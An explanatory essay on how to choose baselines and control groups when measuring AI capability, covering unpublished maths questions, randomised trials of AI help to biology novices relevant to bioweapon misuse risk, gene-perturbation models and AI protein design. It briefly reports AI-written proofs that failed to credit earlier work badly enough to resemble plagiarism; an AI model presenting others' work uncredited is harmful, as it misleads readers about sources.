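One way to rule out a forgotten paper as the source of an AI's answer is to use questions whose answers exist but have never been public. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten questions from their own research in February and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. Anyone could try the questions, and there were no rules about human help. OpenAI published attempts at all ten, and dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that at least five were probably correct. OpenAI had also been confident about one that experts later judged wrong.

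*First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes the second round, a proper test in which the organisers chose ten new questions and ran four systems themselves: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three scaffolds from university teams. Thirty experts reviewed the 39 answers without knowing which system had written them. Seven of the ten questions received at least one passing grade, but that result combines all four systems and isn't the score of any one of them. Some solutions failed to credit earlier work so badly that reviewers would have called it plagiarism if a person had done it.

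First Proof also has a human baseline, because mathematicians have already solved all its questions. The test therefore can't show AI solving something people could not, but it could measure how much time AI saves if contributors recorded how long each proof took them. The organisers could also give the questions to other mathematicians before releasing the answers, and let half of them use ordinary AI tools. That would come closer than any existing study to answering the question that Navier–Stokes left open.

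Random sampling is another way to avoid choosing problems that suit the AI. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) collected conjectures from recent mathematics papers, and a second check removed 337 of 2,261 because they weren't really open. The researchers then drew 200 papers at random and took one conjecture from each. OpenAI's models made up to three attempts at each conjecture, at a median cost of $0.41 to $1.71 per attempt.

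The models offered 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and 84% of these passed a review by another copy of the model. That is about 105 of the 200 conjectures, a far higher share than in OpenAI's October release or on Bloom's list. However, no experts checked the answers, and some relied on careless wording in the conjectures. One model "refuted" a number theory conjecture with the trivial group, which has only one element and which the conjecture was probably meant to exclude.

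The conjectures were also only a few months old, and in many cases perhaps nobody except the people who posed them had tried to solve them. A random sample gives an unbiased success rate for conjectures of this kind, but a conjecture this new may be open only because the people who posed it were busy with other work. To measure how much AI helps, the researchers could ask those people to spend a day on a random subset, with and without AI.

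## What should the control group be allowed to use in trials of AI help with biology?

Researchers have already run trials in which people attempt the same biology work with and without AI, largely because an AI that teaches students laboratory skills could also help someone make a biological weapon. In the standard design, researchers recruit novices and randomly assign them to use either the internet alone or both the internet and AI. The internet-only group is the control, needed because an AI that explains a dangerous method adds no risk if a web search would have taught the same person just as well.

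For any one type of attacker, the misuse risk that AI adds is roughly

$$N \times (p_{\text{AI}} - p_{\text{control}}) \times H$$

where $N$ is the number of people who would try, $p_{\text{AI}}$ and $p_{\text{control}}$ are their chances of success with and without AI, and $H$ is the harm a success would cause. A trial estimates only the difference in brackets, using harmless tasks. The rules for the control group determine $p_{\text{control}}$, so they can change the answer as much as the choice of AI model does.

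### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest public trial of AI help with biology took place in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off.

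Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, so they had to find a method, choose materials and learn to use the equipment themselves. The scientists who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. Three "core" tasks, done with a harmless virus that can't reproduce by itself, represented the main skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence.

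Active Site, the research non-profit that ran the trial, published these success rates:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row shows the main measure, which the researchers registered in advance. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The P-value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well about 76% of the time.

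Other measures favoured AI. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner than the control group, and they had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Those 21 results are weaker evidence than they seem, because anyone who reached a late step in a task was also counted for the earlier steps.

### What nine finishers can show

The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it. The 95% range runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group's completion rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the rate without AI.

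The trial could have detected only a very large benefit. With five finishers in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 finishers, or 17% of its members, to pass the usual 5% significance threshold on the same test. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

They had expected many more people to finish. So had the biologists and expert forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, whose median predictions were that 27% would finish with AI and 12% without. The forecasters overestimated both what novices could do with the internet alone and what AI would add. According to METR, one of whose researchers helped run the trial, people had previously disagreed widely about how capable such novices were.

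Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and it concerns single tasks rather than the whole sequence, but it uses much more of the data than a count of the nine finishers would. Modest help from mid-2025 models seems more likely than none, and a threefold improvement on a typical task seems unlikely.

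A smaller trial had the opposite problem, a task that the researchers judged too easy for the control group. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, gave a three-day task to ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no laboratory experience. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 completed it, compared with one of the five with only the internet. After a second attempt, four people in the ChatGPT group and three in the internet group had completed it. The researchers recommend tasks that almost nobody can finish without AI.

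This advice makes statistical sense, because if nobody in Active Site's internet group had finished, five finishers in the AI group would have been enough for a clear result. But a task can be so hard that nobody finishes it even with AI. Recording each step, as both teams did, still provides some information in that case.

### Much larger gains at a computer

AI helped far more in a computer-only study by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

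The paper describes this as "4.16 times more accurate", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the phrase. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer in the two groups. The share of right answers rose only about 3.5-fold. That is still a large gain, and the range for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, makes chance an unlikely explanation.

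Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests for which the study had expert scores. On virology troubleshooting, novices with AI scored 27.7%, experts 22.2% and novices without AI 5.1%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The experts also couldn't use AI, so the result doesn't show that AI makes a novice as capable as an expert who uses it too.

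On most of the tests, the best model alone did better than the novices using AI. In one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, while the novices with AI scored 25.3%. The novices often failed to get the models' best answers or didn't trust them. A trial of novices with AI can therefore underestimate what people will achieve once they learn to use the same model well.

AI gave no clear advantage on one of the eight sets of problems, where novices scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without. The researchers had given both groups the published paper behind that task, and they suspect this removed the hardest part, finding the right source. The comparison has other flaws, including missing instructions and some refusals by the models. But if the researchers are right, a librarian or teacher who pointed people to that paper could have replaced much of AI's help.

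### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

Written tests leave out much of what makes laboratory work hard. Experts write the questions and include the relevant details, but a beginner with a failed experiment may not know which details matter. Beginners also need physical skills and have to recognise what they are seeing. Both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. In early tests at Los Alamos, volunteers repeatedly got instructions from ChatGPT to press a red button that their equipment did not have.

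The gap may not be limited to beginners. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

However, lack of hands-on skill doesn't fully explain Active Site's result. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied the AI group's conversations and notebooks for the DNA task, the only task on which that group did worse. Before the lab work, participants had to choose the right materials, which they could do entirely at a computer.

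The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Many had also requested wrong ones, and according to their notebooks, only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, whereas 12 out of 56 would be 21%. The people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work, so correct advice wouldn't necessarily have raised everyone to 41%. But the models often gave wrong advice on a problem that required no manual skill.

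Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial could therefore show a larger effect, even if AI has not become better at teaching manual skills.

Participants may also have used the models poorly. They all had four hours of general training in using AI, but 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, even though a photograph of an experiment might have helped a model find the problem. However, participants who used AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. During the trial, people with access came to think AI was less helpful, while people without it grew more confident that it would have helped them.

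### What counts as working without AI?

To keep AI out of its control group, Active Site blocked all known AI tools and the AI-written summaries in search results on the participants' devices and network. Scale AI and SecureBio told people in their study to use a search setting without summaries and checked the records of the study's AI platform, but they could not rule out AI use elsewhere.

If people in the control group secretly use AI, the two groups become more alike and the measured uplift will usually shrink. In Active Site's trial, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

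The control group should be allowed to use AI search summaries if the trial measures what a new chatbot adds for an ordinary person today. Blocking the summaries suits a trial that measures everything AI adds to the older web.

Rules about human help are harder to set. Active Site's participants could read online textbooks and discussion forums, but they couldn't post questions, send messages or use email. This stopped outsiders from doing the work, but it also removed help that a real learner would have. A trial could instead let both groups use every realistic source of help and give only one of them AI. AI would still be the only planned difference, but its benefit would probably be smaller because a forum or teacher could answer some of the same questions.

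The Los Alamos pilot is weak evidence of this. Experts advised people who got stuck, including before a second attempt, and the gap between the groups narrowed from two people to one. With five people in each group, the change could easily be chance.

Whether the control group should have a mentor depends on whose choices the trial represents. A university choosing whether to spend money on AI or on another instructor should compare the AI group with students who have the instructor. A lone attacker may avoid asking people for help because they could become suspicious, so Active Site's rules are more realistic for that case.

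Time limits can favour either group. AI helped Active Site's participants grow cells sooner, so a shorter trial might have made AI's advantage on that task look larger. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, scores with AI rose over time on most tests while scores without it hardly changed, so a shorter limit would have made AI look less useful. Results at several points are more informative than a single final score, especially when a determined attacker could work for longer than any trial lasts.

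### Should the trials test trained people instead?

Some critics argue that novices are the wrong people to test. Trained biologists know what to ask and can spot bad answers, so a new model should help them first. If governments wait until beginners succeed, they may miss an earlier rise in danger. Past attackers also had training. The Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science, and US investigators blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a government biodefence researcher.

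The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose a country has 1,000 untrained people for every trained biologist, and the same share of each group would attempt an attack. If each success does equal harm, AI adds more risk through novices unless it raises a biologist's chance of success by over 1,000 times as many percentage points as a novice's. That could happen if a novice's chance stays near zero. But some experts could carry out an attack without AI, so AI would add little to their chance of success.

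Critics of novice trials emphasise one part of the formula, the rise in the chance of success, while defenders emphasise another, the number of people. Neither argument is a reason to test only one group. The most useful group to add next may be people with some university training in biology. They are much more numerous than experts, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that they may gain more from AI than novices because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. According to the review, experts in the relevant field would probably gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting.

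OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) already tested trained people, both biology experts and students. It found that GPT-4, which is now far out of date, gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

METR warns that trials with experts will be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success is hard to define when the task is new research. Experts also differ widely in ability, so randomly assigned groups need to be large. Researchers could reduce that problem by comparing each expert's work with and without AI, as Basque and colleagues did with reverse engineers. They might still struggle to find experts willing to work without AI, as METR did with software developers.

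### Tools from 2021 or tools from today?

Companies need a baseline to decide when a model requires stronger safeguards. The "High" threshold for biology and chemistry in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concerns help for novices. It uses the same 2021 baseline as the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

The framework defines a novice as anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". Its novices might therefore know more than some of Active Site's participants, since 18% of all those participants came from the humanities or other non-science fields.

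The "Critical" threshold has no baseline date. A model reaches it if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human involvement when connected to laboratory equipment. The company sets a different baseline for each risk, and for AI that speeds up AI research the framework uses 2024 rather than 2021.

OpenAI still uses its thresholds. It rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cybersecurity under the same framework and later said it couldn't rule out Critical capabilities in newer results. OpenAI acknowledges in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that its biology assessments depend on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon.

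Besides catching a series of small increases, a fixed baseline date prevents companies from using one another's models as an excuse. If five companies offer equally helpful models, each can truthfully say that its own adds nothing to what the other four already provide. But if all five companies removed that help, the whole uplift would disappear. A baseline from before any of these models existed makes each company responsible for the help its own model gives.

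The case for letting the control group use today's tools is strongest when the decision is about a single release. If anyone can already download a model that is nearly as helpful, withholding the new one would prevent little uplift and deny legitimate users its other benefits. A fixed baseline also becomes less useful for comparing models once one has crossed the threshold, because any later model that helps at least as much will cross it too.

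OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline to determine whether a model counts as High, but it may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. This is reasonable as long as OpenAI publishes how its model compares with both the 2021 baseline and the rival's model. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether weaker safeguards reflect a safer model or a less careful competitor.

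A true 2021 baseline is also hard to test. Active Site's control group used the 2025 web with AI tools blocked, so it had access to videos, papers and perhaps AI-written pages that didn't exist in 2021. Researchers could limit a control group to an archived copy of the older web, but many pages and videos would be missing. A baseline of today's web without AI tools is probably close enough, and trials should describe it in those terms.

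### Tests of the newest models

The laboratory trials described here used models from 2025 or earlier. More recent written tests still show improvement, but the results need careful interpretation. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many test questions no longer distinguish between models and that recent gains are mostly on the difficult questions.

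Some late-2026 studies use realistic laboratory records but no human users. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents 20 real situations from past drug and genetics research and asked what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria, which the researchers had based on the laboratory's actual decisions. One-sentence hints showed that the models often had the necessary knowledge but didn't apply it unprompted. A trained user could supply such a hint more easily than a novice, which is another reason to test both. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes a similar test with 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data.

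These tests can identify a model's mistakes, but they can't show how much a person would gain from using it. Measuring that gain requires a new trial, and Active Site's results can help researchers choose tasks of suitable difficulty. Researchers should still recruit a new control group, because the success rate without AI could change with different participants or laboratory conditions.

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year instead of before every release. It says most of the costs are fixed, so letting participants use another model adds little cost. Giving each model its own group would still require more people, but a trial with three groups could compare the web without AI, a widely available model, and the newest model. This would measure both the total uplift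 from AI and the part due to the latest release.

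## Do AI models for biology beat simpler statistics and specialised software?

Researchers can test some biological AI without recruiting a control group, by comparing its predictions with the results of past experiments. For example, a model can predict how switching a gene on or off in a cell changes the expression (level of activity) of many other genes. Laboratories can measure these changes for single genes, but 20,000 human genes form about 200 million pairs, far too many to test. A model that reliably predicted the effects of switching pairs of genes would be very useful.

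### The additive baseline

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models. Five (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) are foundation models, which learn general patterns from huge numbers of cells before researchers adapt them to a task. The other two are GEARS and CPA. The main dataset came from an experiment that switched on 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes in human cells. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of switching on the other half.

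The first baseline predicts that nothing changes. The second adds the effects of the two single genes:

$$\hat{y}_{AB} = y_A + y_B - y_0$$

Here $y_0$ is expression in untreated cells, and $y_A$ and $y_B$ are expression after switching on gene A or gene B alone. The values are logarithms, so adding them multiplies the effects. If A doubles a gene's expression and B triples it, the baseline predicts a sixfold rise.

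Take an invented example with three genes whose expression the laboratory measures:

| | Gene X | Gene Y | Gene Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated cells | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| A alone | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| B alone | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Additive prediction for both | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Measured with both | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.9 |

The additive prediction is off by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' main measure is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, which is 0.73 here. Predicting no change gives 1.82.

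On the real data, all seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline, even though they trained on 62 pairs and the baseline used no data on pairs. The baseline is hard to beat because most effects do add up. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found clear departures from the sum in only about 4% of 124,000 cases.

Biologists would most want a model to find those departures, called genetic interactions, and the additive baseline can't predict any of them. But none of the models found them better than the no-change baseline did. That baseline flags genes where the two single effects add up to a large change, and in effect predicts that the true change will be smaller. In the example, it would correctly flag gene Z first. In most real interactions, the joint effect is smaller than the sum. The deep models rarely predicted the opposite type, and were usually wrong when they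 did.

The other test used single genes that had not been switched off or on in the training data. The baselines were a simple linear model and the average response to all the genes in the training data. No deep model consistently beat either baseline. A linear model also trained on a similar experiment in another cell type beat everything else. The deep models lacked that extra data, so the result suggests that more experiments of this kind may help more than a larger model.

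Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues took some care to be fair to the models. They asked the developers to review their code, and they gave UCE information from the test data that could only have helped it. But they mostly used default settings and limited the final training of GEARS and scFoundation to three days.

Earlier claims of success had relied on weaker baselines, much as in the survey of fluid solvers. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* compared GEARS on single genes with three baselines: CPA, a no-change prediction, and a model that spreads effects through a network of genes. CPA was not designed to predict the effects of unseen genes. The linear model in scGPT's original tests seems to have predicted no change for every unseen gene, so it was probably equivalent to the no-change baseline.

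Other groups got similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) reported in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that a simple method beat the leading deep models. *Systema* found that averages did about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT across ten datasets.

### Does the measure reward predicting the average?

Defenders of the deep models blame the usual measures. *Diversity by Design* (2025) examines how an average that ignores which gene was switched off can beat a model that tries to account for it.

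A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose each experiment raises 10 genes out of 1,000 by one unit, a different 10 each time. The average response is then close to zero for every gene. Predicting that average gives a total squared error of about 10, almost all of it from the 10 genes that changed. A model that predicts those 10 perfectly but is off by 0.15 on each of the other 990 has a total squared error of about 22, so it scores worse than the average even though it correctly identified the experiment's effect.

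*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, published in October 2025, tested 13 measures for scoring predictions on 14 datasets. It used uninformative predictions as negative controls and a prediction built from duplicate measurements, which should score well, as a positive control. A well-calibrated measure puts a wide gap between the two. Squared error and a common measure of correlation with the change from untreated cells often failed to separate them well. Measures that gave more weight to the affected genes, or that used rankings, consistently produced a wide gap.

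On the well-calibrated measures, the deep models beat the average, the no-change prediction and the linear model, but they beat the additive baseline only in some cases. This is a serious reply, partly because the controls give a reason for preferring a measure regardless of which model wins. The reply is stronger for single genes than for pairs, because Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had also scored the pairs using only the most strongly affected genes, and the additive baseline still won.

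A new measure can also require a new baseline. If a study counted errors only on the 10 genes that changed, the model in the example would score perfectly, but so would a rule that predicted a one-unit rise in all 1,000 genes. The average is hard to beat under squared error but easy to beat under this measure, while the opposite is true of the rule that every gene rises. Researchers therefore have to choose the baseline and the measure together, by asking which prediction could score well on that measure without containing any useful information.

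The choice of measure and baseline should also depend on the laboratory's goal. A laboratory looking for surprising gene pairs should count how many of the interactions flagged by the model are real, and compare the model with the no-change baseline. One that can test only 50 single genes should count how many of the model's top 50 have the desired effect, and compare that with the count for 50 genes chosen by their known functions.

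An overall winner may not mean much. The 2026 machine-learning conference paper *Where Simple Baselines Fail* examined nine datasets and found that simple baselines had already nearly solved about 40% of the tests. No model can improve much on those, so including them in an average hides what the models achieve on the rest. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out". The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that the deep models tested in 2025 added little beyond a simple sum when predicting the overall response to a pair of genes.

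### GPT-6's protein designs

In biology, general-purpose models compete instead with software built for one job. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that GPT-6.2 had designed minibinders, small proteins meant to stick to a chosen target protein. Such proteins could eventually become drugs. A partner laboratory tested 322 designs against five targets, and 35 (10.9%) showed evidence of binding.

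GPT-6.2 proposed the three-dimensional shapes using reasoning and ordinary code. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model called SolubleMPNN then chose each protein's amino acids, and that two structure-prediction models filtered the candidates. The 10.9% hit rate is therefore the combined result of GPT-6.2 and these specialised models.

凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares this hit rate with the 19% in the original study of RFdiffusion, a widely used specialised model for designing protein shapes. OpenAI acknowledges that its rate is lower but points out that hit rates depend heavily on how strictly a team filters its designs and what it counts as binding. The two studies also had only three targets in common.

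*Latent-X* (2025), which presents a rival specialised model from the company Latent Labs, lists published hit rates for those three targets. OpenAI's total of 322 designs averages about 64 per target. Assuming an even split, the comparison looks like this:

| Target | GPT-6.2 binders | GPT-6.2 hit rate (approximate) | RFdiffusion | AlphaProteo | Latent-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PD-L1 | 5 | 8% | 12.6% | 15% | 49% |
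| IL-7Rα | 3 | 5% | 33.7% | 25% | 26% |
| TrkA | 1 | 2% | 6.3% | 9% | 10% |

GPT-6.2 found 9 binders for these targets. At their published rates, the specialised pipelines would have found about 32 to 55 with the same number of designs. So the gap on shared targets is probably wider than the gap between 10.9% and 19%. The other 26 of GPT-6.2's 35 binders were for IL-17A and VEGF-A, which aren't in the table.

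This comparison is still rough, because the laboratories used different tests, binding thresholds and filtering. Latent Labs generated 20,000 designs for each target and tested 100, so its hit rate partly reflects how well its filters work. *Latent-X* comes from a company that sells access to its model, although the RFdiffusion and AlphaProteo figures also come from those models' developers.

Newer specialised models may do better still. *SeedProteo* (2025) reports hit rates of 70% to 80% on PD-L1 and a coronavirus protein, but these rates come from only ten designs per target. Seven binders out of ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

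Researchers could find out what GPT-6.2 contributed by replacing only the step it performed. GPT-6.2 and RFdiffusion would each propose the same number of shapes for the same targets, and the same software would choose the amino acids and filter the results. One laboratory would test equal numbers of designs from each, without knowing which model had proposed them. A third group should come from a simple script that arranges standard helices. If many of the script's designs also bound their targets, most of the credit would belong to the specialised software.

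OpenAI has compared its models with specialised software in computer tests. On MotifBench, a test of designing proteins around a required feature, 43.7% of the designs from its latest internal model met the criteria, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. The internal model may be better at proposing protein shapes, but OpenAI has not confirmed this in the laboratory. Specialised software is much better at predicting a whole protein's structure from its sequence. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the specialised model ESMFold2 averaged 0.93, compared with 0.38 for OpenAI's best internal model.

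GPT-6.2 did much better when it redesigned proteins that already worked. In one test, 128 of 182 altered antibody fragments (70%) still bound their targets. But a method that changed nothing would score close to 100%, so interpreting the hit rate requires knowing how much the fragments were changed. A suitable baseline would be a specialised model that changes the same number of amino acids in the same places.

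### Why hit rates on different targets can't be compared

Some proteins have an obvious groove for a binder to fit into, while others are flat or awkwardly shaped. Latent-X had a hit rate of 64% on its easiest minibinder target and 10% on its hardest, with the same method and number of designs. Latent Labs could have reported a hit rate of 58% if it had tested only its two easiest targets, or 18% if it had tested only its two hardest.

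A low hit rate on a hard target can be a better result than a high rate on an easy one. In *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026), an AI agent guided a search for binders to GM2A, a protein for which nobody had reported a newly designed binder. Six of about 90 designs bound fairly strongly, a hit rate of 6.7%. Another group had earlier tested 30 designs and found no binders. But a method with a true hit rate of 6.7% would find nothing in 30 tries about 12% of the time, so the earlier failure is only weak evidence that the new method is better.

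Claims about Claude have the same problem. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that two of its models had designed binders for 14 of 15 targets, and that 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) had bound. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* compares these results with a typical industry rate of 10% to 15%, but that range isn't for the same 15 targets. The results for a single protein, RBX1, allow a more useful comparison, because 40% of Claude's designs bound to it, compared with 3.7% of the entries in an earlier public competition.

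Even this doesn't show that Claude beats an expert. The 3.7% is an average across everyone who entered, whereas a company would hire one of the better designers. Adaptyv Bio, the testing company that ran the competition, also warns that a fair comparison should include only other small binders designed from scratch.

Claude also ran existing open-source design software, following a prompt from Anthropic that explained how to conduct such a project. The specialised software therefore contributed to the AI's result and was not a baseline for it. The missing baseline is a skilled person with the same software, instructions and computing budget, and the same 24 to 48 hours. Even if that person matched Claude's hit rate, Claude could save a laboratory a lot of labour.

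### A 79-fold improvement over an untuned kit

When an AI improves a laboratory method in an experiment, it matters who tuned the baseline. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes how GPT-5, now an old model, improved a routine procedure for copying DNA. The procedure joins pieces of DNA and puts the result into harmless bacteria, which copy it. GPT-5 proposed changes and people carried them out. The final version produced 79 times as many correct copies as the baseline from the same amount of DNA.

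The baseline was a commercial kit based on Gibson assembly, a standard way of joining DNA, used with its normal protocol. The manufacturer had presumably put a lot of work into the kit, but with other goals as well. Gibson assembly is popular partly because everything happens in one tube at one temperature, and OpenAI let GPT-5 drop those restrictions. Nobody had tuned the baseline for this measure, while GPT-5 got 57 experiments, 44 on joining the DNA and 13 on getting it into the bacteria.

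The 79-fold gain therefore shows how far GPT-5 moved from its starting point. OpenAI describes no group that tried to improve the same procedure by conventional means with 57 experiments of its own. If such a group had achieved a gain of $c$, GPT-5's advantage as a ratio would be

$$\frac{79}{c}$$

GPT-5's version would be about 32 times as good as the conventional one if the conventional gain were 2.5, and 2.6 times as good if it were 30.

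The two halves of the procedure give some idea of what $c$ might be. GPT-5's changes to the joining step improved the result 2.6-fold. OpenAI cites an earlier improvement of about 2.5-fold to this type of reaction, made without AI. The set-ups differed, but this suggests that conventional work could have come close on that step. GPT-5 achieved its gain by adding two proteins that OpenAI believes nobody had combined in a laboratory method before. Removing either protein made the result worse, which is good evidence that the idea worked.

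Most of the 79-fold gain came from the other step, where a simple change in handling the bacteria gave a 36-fold improvement. Other researchers had already reported applying a similar idea at an earlier stage. A skilled biologist with 13 attempts might well have tried it, although OpenAI says people usually avoid such handling because they consider the cells fragile. So $c$ could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to more than 30, which makes the uplift uncertain too.

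Two control groups would narrow this range. In one, molecular biologists without AI would plan 57 experiments with the same freedom to change the protocol. In the other, a standard statistical method would vary temperatures, times and quantities. The statistical method could tune only variables listed in advance, so it could not add a new protein. If GPT-5 beat the statistical method but not the biologists, its advantage would come from proposing ideas that a biologist could also have had.

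Each group would also need to repeat its best results. OpenAI measured each candidate only once in the first round, and the best of 44 single measurements is likely to be partly luck. When it retested the top eight joining reactions, many showed smaller effects. The final figures come from three repeats, so they are much more reliable than those from the first round.

Whether GPT-5's new joining method beats the standard kit also depends on the measure. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to replace the kit for most purposes, because the kit is simpler and more robust. The new method might help a lot when a laboratory needs a huge number of different DNA copies, but the kit is already enough for a laboratory that needs a single correct copy.
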